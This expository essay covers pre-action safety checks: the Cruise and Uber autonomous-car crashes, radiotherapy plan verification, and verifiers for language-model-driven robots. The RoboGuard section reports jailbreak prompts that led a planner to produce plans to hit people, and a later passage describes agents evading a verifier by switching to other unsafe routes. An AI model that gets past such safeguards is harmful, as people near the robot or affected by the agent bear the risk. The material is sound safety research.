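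Cheap sensors are enough for both checks: a switch can confirm that the drone's latch has locked, and a scale in the mount can show whether the parcel is still there. If the drone gets no reply to its release command, it should weigh its load before trying again.

Moving off after a stop is a new action and needs its own check. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but struck her, and then stopped. According to Cruise's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, the car's collision-detection software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her forward. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the car moved about 20 feet and reached 7.7 miles per hour before it stopped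 again.

The car should have stayed where it was if there was even a small probability that someone was under it. Moving could do that person terrible harm, while waiting another minute would have done little harm. Pulling over is still a sensible response to many collisions, because a car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard.

Exponent reported that a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but that the software neither classified nor tracked them. Losing track of a pedestrian after the car has hit her is not evidence that she has gone, so the software should have required positive evidence that the space around and under the car was clear.

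Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay put after such a collision. It estimated that the old software might repeat the mistake once every 10 million to 100 million miles, too rarely for ordinary test driving to reveal reliably. Driverless cars use learned components to perceive the road, but the recall report does not state whether the collision-detection software was learned, so the case is better evidence about where to put a check than about the errors of trained models.

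### Actions that must not wait

So far we have assumed that doing nothing is safer than acting. But delaying a protective action such as emergency braking is dangerous, and a check in the wrong place can cause deaths.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour and first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road.

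The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, to avoid hard braking after false alarms. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the danger or find a way round it, or the human operator time to take over, but the operator was not watching the road. After the delay, the software calculated that even its maximum braking could not prevent the collision. Uber had designed it to sound a warning and slow the car gradually in such cases, and it did so 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour.

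At 45 miles per hour, with brakes that respond in 0.3 seconds and slow the car at 7 m/s², the car would have needed about 35 metres to stop. The commit point for avoiding the collision was therefore about 1.7 seconds before the impact, and the software recognised the danger half a second later. By a rough calculation, full braking from then could still have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 27 miles per hour.

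The Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber's assessment of the risks. The changing labels came from the car's learned perception, but engineers had written the rules that discarded the record of her movement and delayed braking. Uber had also disconnected the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash for the investigation, and its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them. Uber later removed the braking delay from its own system.

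A car therefore needs the opposite default to the drone's. If its verifier is uncertain about an obstacle ahead, it should let the car brake. The same decision rule applies, but waiting is now the more harmful mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the object ahead is a person, and that failing to brake for a person would do 1,000 times as much harm as braking needlessly. On average, braking then prevents more than 100 times the harm it causes.

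Needless hard braking is still a hazard, but engineers can reduce it by checking earlier and by starting with a mild response that the car can undo. If the Uber car had slowed to 30 miles per hour while its classification of the detected object was uncertain, it would have needed only about 17 metres to stop.

An aircraft about to touch down has no default action that is always safe. If a sensor fails just above the runway, landing may be dangerous, but so may climbing away, especially with little fuel or a damaged engine. Airlines therefore make the decision earlier, while both options are still good. Crews check their speed, height and descent rate at set points in the descent, often at 1,000 or 500 feet, and climb away if these are outside the limits. Once they use reverse thrust after landing, they normally commit to stopping.

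| Type of action | If the verifier fails or doesn't answer in time |
|---|---|
| Safe to withhold, such as dropping a parcel | Block the action |
| Protective, such as emergency braking | Allow the action |
| No safe default, such as a landing | Follow the option chosen in advance for that moment |

Schiaparelli's designers decided in advance that the lander would trust its radar after five seconds. That choice failed because they had considered only one of the two ways the sensors could disagree.

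### Checks before the beam

Radiotherapy is well suited to checks of this kind. A delivered dose of radiation cannot be undone, but staff can usually delay a session by a few hours or a day without much harm. Most treatments are also split into several sessions. If staff discover an error after the first of 25 equal sessions, it has affected only 4% of the treatment. Some treatments deliver the whole dose in a single session, so the checks have to find any error before it starts.

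In radiotherapy, doctors outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan, and a planning program calculates how the machine should aim its beams. Before the first session, many hospitals have a separate program recalculate the dose from the finished plan. They may also deliver the plan to a measuring device instead of a patient. IROC, a laboratory in Houston, tests whether hospitals deliver the dose they planned by sending them a plastic model of a head and neck with detectors inside. In *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, Kry, Glenn and colleagues (2019) compared 339 of these test results with independent recalculations and with the hospitals' own measurements. At the usual thresholds, recalculation was 12 times as sensitive to failing plans as the measurements. Neither method was good at detecting smaller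 errors.

The recalculation protects against mistakes in the planning program's model of the beam, but not against a wrong outline, because both programs start from the same outline. This matters more now that learned components draw many of the outlines. If a learned component leaves out part of a tumour, the two programs' results can match perfectly for a plan that misses that part.

A second model can check the outline, for example by drawing its own. The usual measure of overlap, called the Dice score, is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. It is 1 for identical outlines. Suppose an organ fills 1,000 small cubes of the scan and the first model leaves out a strip of 50. If the second model outlines the organ perfectly, the score is 2 × 950/(950 + 1,000), or 0.97. That is a high score, but if the missing strip lies next to the tumour, the machine may give it a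 damaging dose. A verifier should therefore also measure the greatest distance between the two outlines and how much the difference changes the dose.

Wang, Maniscalco and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making for Clinical Assessment of Auto-Segmented Contour Quality*, trained a model to grade outlines drawn by another model. The grading model estimates its own uncertainty so that staff can review the doubtful cases. For outlines of the rectum in prostate patients, it was right more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on only 30 human-graded outlines. The result is encouraging for a busy clinic, but it covers one organ, and an accuracy figure does not give the false-accept rate. If both models learned from outlines by the same doctors, both may also reproduce those doctors' habits.

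Staff have the least time for checks in adaptive treatment, where the hospital takes a new scan and redraws the outlines while the patient lies on the table. Bladders fill and bowels move within minutes, so a slow and thorough check may approve an outline that no longer fits the patient. A fast second model can help by sending only the doubtful outlines to a doctor. If the check still takes too long, staff can take another scan before they switch on the beam.

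## Checks before action in robots run by foundation models

The drone's verifier only has to check whether the yard is clear. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may stack cups one minute and fetch a hammer the next, so its verifier has to assess movements that no engineer listed in advance. Researchers have tried several kinds of check for such robots, but most of the experiments measure whether the robot completes more tasks rather than whether it does less harm.

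### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start from a model pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. Roboticists call the resulting controller a policy. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) used a policy called OpenVLA, which outputs seven numbers at each step. Three set how far the gripper moves, three set how far it turns, and the last sets whether it is open or closed.

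Large models are slow, so many newer policies output a short sequence of movements, called a chunk, and the robot carries out several of these movements before using a new image. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with an arm that takes 30 steps a second and a policy that plans 20 steps ahead. If the arm carries out the whole chunk, it moves for two-thirds of a second without reacting to anything new. In their simulations, the success rate fell below 80% on most sets of tasks when the robot carried out more than 15 steps per chunk.

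General-purpose language models now direct robots too. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes systems in which the model interprets the request, then calls a trained policy, a motion planner or a program it has just written.

None of these systems receives an engineering specification. The instruction "Put the banana in the yellow basket" states a goal but omits the glass next to the basket and the person reaching across the table. The right behaviour also depends on the room and on what the user wants, and the user may ask for the blue cup when the robot is already reaching for the red one.

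A language model could translate each request into a formal specification, but if the translation is wrong, a verifier that checks plans against it can approve the wrong plan. Dantas and colleagues cite one benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of such translations into a planning language had the right meaning, though a narrower task may be easier.

### Rules written from the scene

One answer is to leave the request aside and write down what the robot must not do in this particular place. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a verifier of this kind called RoboGuard. It checks the plans of a wheeled robot that a language model, GPT-4o, directs:

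1. Engineers give RoboGuard three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
2. A second instance of GPT-4o reads a map that lists the places the robot can reach and the objects near them. It turns each rule into formal constraints, such as never driving to the spot where a person is standing.
3. A conventional program translates the proposed plan into the same notation and tests it against the constraints.
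4. If the plan violates a constraint, the program replaces it with one that satisfies them all.

Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the plan produced by step 4 always satisfies the constraints. RoboGuard can therefore fail only if the constraints or the map are wrong. For example, some tests depended on GPT-4o recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. The instance that writes the constraints never receives the user's request, so a malicious user cannot use the request to make it drop a rule.

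The team tested seven harmful tasks, such as driving into a person or blocking an emergency exit. Each task was worded in ten ways and tried in three kinds of simulated setting, for 210 trials per type of prompt. The planner refused almost all direct requests. Prompts designed to get round its safety training led it to produce unsafe plans in up to 92.3% of trials, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. Even when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state, only 5.2% of attempts succeeded.

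On a physical robot, all 35 of the strongest prompts led to unsafe plans without RoboGuard, and none did with it. At 95% confidence, the true rate of unsafe plans with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%, and the 35 prompts were only seven tasks in five wordings each. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks with RoboGuard running, but RoboGuard could still wrongly reject up to 26% of safe tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues report that RoboGuard adds one model query of about 4,300 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), but they don't convert this into seconds.

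One physical test shows that RoboGuard's protection depends on the robot's map. The team told the robot to find a person and collide with them. At first the map contained no person, so RoboGuard had no constraint against hitting one and let the robot explore. It added the constraint once the mapping software had found somebody. If the software had missed that person, RoboGuard would have had no constraint to block the collision.

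### Scoring several candidate movements

RoboMonkey checks individual movements instead of whole plans. It samples a few movements from OpenVLA and generates variations on them to get, for example, 16 candidates. A second learned model scores each candidate, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one.

Kwok and colleagues trained this verifier on recordings from Bridge V2, a public collection of more than 40,000 robot demonstrations. They had a policy propose several movements for each recorded scene and calculated which of any two was closer to what the robot did. The verifier learned from 20 million such comparisons to give the closer movement a higher score.

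RoboMonkey raised success rates in simulation and on a real arm. On four simulated tasks, it succeeded 47.5% of the time, about 9 percentage points more than OpenVLA alone. On a set of longer tasks in another simulator, with both the policy and the verifier retrained for it, success rose from 49.8% to 56.5%. The physical test had four tasks with ten trials each, and successes rose from 14 trials (35%) to 24 (60%). With so few trials, the true gain could be from about 4 to 46 points. Adding a verifier doesn't always help, since an earlier one, V-GPS, made OpenVLA slightly worse in the same simulation.

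These numbers are weak evidence about safety. OpenVLA made no progress on the banana task because it couldn't tell the yellow banana from the yellow basket. That failure harmed nothing, so fixing it made the robot more useful but no safer. In another task, OpenVLA often hit a wall of the simulated sink area while carrying an aubergine. Fewer collisions would make the robot safer, but the main results count completed tasks and don't include separate rates for collisions, unsafe movements accepted or safe movements blocked.

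RoboMonkey cannot block a movement. If all 16 candidate movements would knock over a glass, the robot still carries out the one with the highest score. Before setting a minimum score, an engineer would have to calibrate the scores against movements labelled safe or unsafe, because the training compares only movements within the same scene. Adding 10 to every score in one scene would leave all those comparisons unchanged, so the same score can mean different things in different scenes.

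The verifier cannot affect the last of the seven numbers, which determines whether the gripper opens. RoboMonkey sets this number by majority vote among OpenVLA's samples and gives every candidate the same value. If the robot is holding a knife above someone's hand and most samples would open the gripper, the verifier can choose only where it opens.

Sampling and scoring 16 candidates takes about 0.65 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 65 centimetres in that time. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit tasks that need rapid control.

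### Rehearsing the movement in simulation

Unlike a scoring model, which outputs a score without a reason, a simulation predicts what will happen, and the prediction can be compared with the result. In *D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026), a large language model writes a simulation of the scene in front of a two-armed robot, including the objects' shapes, weights and friction. The same model then searches for a sequence of movements and specifies what each chunk of the sequence should achieve. Before the robot moves, a conventional program runs the chunk in the simulation. The chunk passes if it stays within the robot's limits and achieves what the model specified.

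The robot's sensors then show whether the real result matched the simulated one. In one attempt to lift a slice of bread out of a rack, the simulated bread rose with the gripper but the real slice stayed where it was. The model reduced the thickness of the simulated slice from 20 to 12 millimetres and replayed the movement. This time the simulated bread slipped too, and the program accepted the correction.

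In the terms used here, the failed lift was a false accept. The planner chose its grip using too large a value for the slice's thickness, and the check used the same value, so it could not detect the error. Measurements of the real bread revealed the error, but only after the robot had moved. Finding the error this late is acceptable when lifting bread, but would not be for a movement that passes its commit point within the chunk.

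The expectations are another weak point because the planner writes them itself. If it doesn't account for the glass next to the toaster, it may omit the condition that the glass must stay upright. The check also doesn't limit how hard the robot presses. While the arm is moving, a monitor stops it if it strays 10 centimetres from the predicted path, which could be too late for a person standing close by.

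Wen and Wang demonstrated D-World on two physical tasks, moving a towel and putting bread in a toaster. They report how well the corrected simulations matched the measurements, but not success rates or rates of false accepts and false rejects. They say they have not yet run systematic comparisons with other methods. In the towel task, each call to the planner took three to six minutes and rebuilding the scene took about 20 minutes, while the robot moved for only seconds at a time. They limit the method to slow tasks for now.

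A person can walk into the room while a model spends five minutes planning. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore proposes a separate monitor that watches the robot and its surroundings at a high rate and can slow or stop the robot under fixed rules, without waiting for the large model. The monitor could use simple rules, a small learned model or both. The simple rules would be easier to verify than the learned model, for the same reasons that a Simplex monitor is easy to verify.

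### Agreement among the policy's own samples

The fastest of the four checks uses no second model. Chen and colleagues test how stable the policy's output is to decide how many movements of a chunk the robot should carry out before it looks again. The policy generates eight chunks for the same image, and a program works out the path each would produce. The program groups similar paths, selects the group that best combines size and tightness, and takes that group's most central path as a draft.

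The policy then recalculates each movement twice, once holding fixed the movements it was more consistent about and once holding fixed all the earlier movements. If a movement changes by more than a set tolerance, the robot carries out only the movements before it and then takes a new picture. In one simulated test, the verification step took 21 milliseconds, and the whole calculation took 36 milliseconds longer than the ordinary policy.

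Suppose the policy is equally likely to pass a glass on the left or on the right. Eight samples would all choose the same side about once in 128 times, so a rule that required them to agree would nearly always detect the uncertainty. If the policy instead mistakes the glass for a shadow and moves straight through it in 99% of samples, all eight would agree on the collision about 92% of the time, and the rule would accept it. Agreement between separate verifiers can mislead when they share a cause of error, and samples from one policy share nearly everything. Chen and colleagues say that their method cannot detect confident mistakes that stay stable across samples.

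In one of the paper's own simulator tests, heavily blurring the camera images raised the share of failed tasks from 1.9% to 34%. The robot still accepted an average of 8.1 of every 10 planned movements, compared with 9.7 with clear images. This suggests that a policy's samples can still agree most of the time when the policy has become far less reliable. The method still did better than a fixed chunk length, which failed on 44% of tasks under the same blur.

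With clear images, its main benefit in simulation was efficiency. One policy's success rate on a standard set of tasks hardly changed, from 97.9% to 98.0%, but the average number of movements between looks rose from 6.3 to 9.8.

On a real arm, Chen and colleagues ran four tasks with 20 or 30 trials each. Averaged across the tasks, the success rate was 84.6%, compared with 79.2% for the best fixed length. The totals were 76 and 72 successes in 90 trials, a difference that chance could easily produce. The whole gain came from hanging a mug on a hook, which succeeded in 12 of 20 trials instead of 7, while stacking cubes went slightly worse. They did not count unsafe movements, and the check can do little about some of the failures. In one, the gripper hid the rim of a mug from the overhead camera, and resampling could not restore the view.

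### How strict the check should be

Rejecting everything doubtful makes any of these checks safer, but the robot then does less. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured this trade-off in software agents that type commands and edit files, not in robots. Its useful idea is to define the correct result of every action before running it. Each trial then has one of three outcomes: the action has the intended effect; the verifier refuses it or it visibly fails; or it does the wrong thing without any error message, which Althoubi calls a silent failure.

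The verifier can check a command's grammar, whether the program it names exists, and whether each option (a setting such as "--color") appears in that program's help text. Althoubi tested the verifier on 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones.

| What the verifier checks | Invalid commands let through | Valid commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
| Also options with long names | 26.5% | 2.3% |
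| All options except one ambiguous kind | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| All options | 4.2% | 10.0% |

The first two checks are exact, so they never block a valid command. Every false reject occurred because the verifier's list was missing a genuine option. The version in the third row ignores a kind of error that the test didn't contain, so it seems to improve on the fourth with no drawback. In real use, some of those errors would get through.

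The right setting depends on how often the agent is wrong. If 200 of 10,000 commands are invalid, the setting in the first row lets through 100 of them and blocks no valid ones. The setting in the third row lets through only about 8 but blocks 686 valid commands. The first setting is probably better for a command that lists files, but 686 interruptions may be acceptable for a command that deletes a disk.

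File edits show the effect of a matching threshold more directly. An edit can quote the text it replaces, and the verifier can require an exact match or accept a similar passage. When Althoubi disturbed the files, exact matching applied 17.6% of edits correctly and never changed the wrong place. Looser matching applied 97.7% correctly but changed the wrong place in 2.3% of trials. For edits with several parts, the same looser setting changed the wrong place 39% of the time, so a threshold that works for simple actions can be dangerous for more complicated ones.

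How the agent describes the action matters even more. When edits identified text by line number instead of quoting it, shifting the text by one line corrupted 99.1% of the files. A robot told to close its gripper at fixed coordinates has a similar problem if someone has moved the cup it was meant to grasp. If the command also describes what should be at that point, it can fail harmlessly when the description doesn't match.

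The percentages won't apply to robots. Althoubi excluded malicious behaviour and created the errors by altering valid commands and disturbing files, so they may not resemble the errors that agents make. When a command is refused, a software agent usually only has to try again, but a robot that stops halfway through a task may be left holding a hot pan.

Adjusting a threshold does not always trade success for safety in this way. When Chen and colleagues tripled their tolerance, from half its usual value to one and a half times, the average number of accepted movements rose only from 9.6 to 9.8 and the success rate stayed within 0.3 points, so tightening the tolerance within that range would hardly make the robot more cautious.

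An agent whose action is blocked can still try another one. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of software agents that handle customers' transactions. The verifier stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents often switched to another unsafe route. In most settings, they finished fewer than one task in 20 both correctly and without breaking a safety rule. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most such findings as very low. The result is still a good reason to count safely and correctly completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

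### Errors that the check shares with the policy

The four checks for robots differ in what they share with the policy.

| Check | Camera images | Pretrained model | Robot demonstrations | Scene model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | Shared, through the map | Shared (GPT-4o) | None used | Shared |
| RoboMonkey | Shared | Different starting model | Shared | None |
| D-World | Shared, with new measurements after each chunk | Shared | None used | Shared |
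| Dynamic execution commitment | Shared | Shared | Shared | None |

All four rely on the robot's own sensors, so a person those sensors miss is likely to be missing from both the plan and the check. RoboMonkey's checker is the pretrained model most separate from the policy, but it learned from the same kind of demonstrations. If none of the recordings shows a hand near the gripper, neither model has learned to avoid one.

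Only the RoboGuard experiments measured joint errors, in which the planner produced an unsafe plan and the verifier let it through. With the strongest prepared prompts, the planner produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials and RoboGuard let them through in 2.3% of trials, so it missed about one unsafe plan in 40. However, the planner's errors were caused by a manipulated request that RoboGuard never received. The test therefore provides little evidence about errors with a shared cause, such as a person missing from the map. That cause was very unlikely to arise in simulation because the team supplied the maps.

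The direct requests are closer to ordinary use. Without RoboGuard, 1.3% of them led to unsafe plans, and with it 0.2% did. If those rates hold, RoboGuard missed about 15% of the planner's errors, six times the share it missed under attack. But 1.3% of 210 trials is about three plans, and 0.2% is less than one, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The RoboMonkey, D-World and dynamic-commitment experiments did not measure joint errors. Kwok et al. and Chen et al. compared task success with and without the check, while Wen and Wang compared predictions with measurements. Althoubi measured the verifier's errors directly, but on invented mistakes, so his results don't show how often it would miss a particular agent's mistakes.

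The drone company's method would also work here. A team could stage kitchen scenes with dummy hands and fragile objects, collect several hundred unsafe movements that the policy proposes, and run the verifier on only those. For RoboGuard, the team could then replace GPT-4o in the verifier with another company's model, or build the verifier's map from a separate sensor. In either case, it would count how many of the same unsafe plans still pass.
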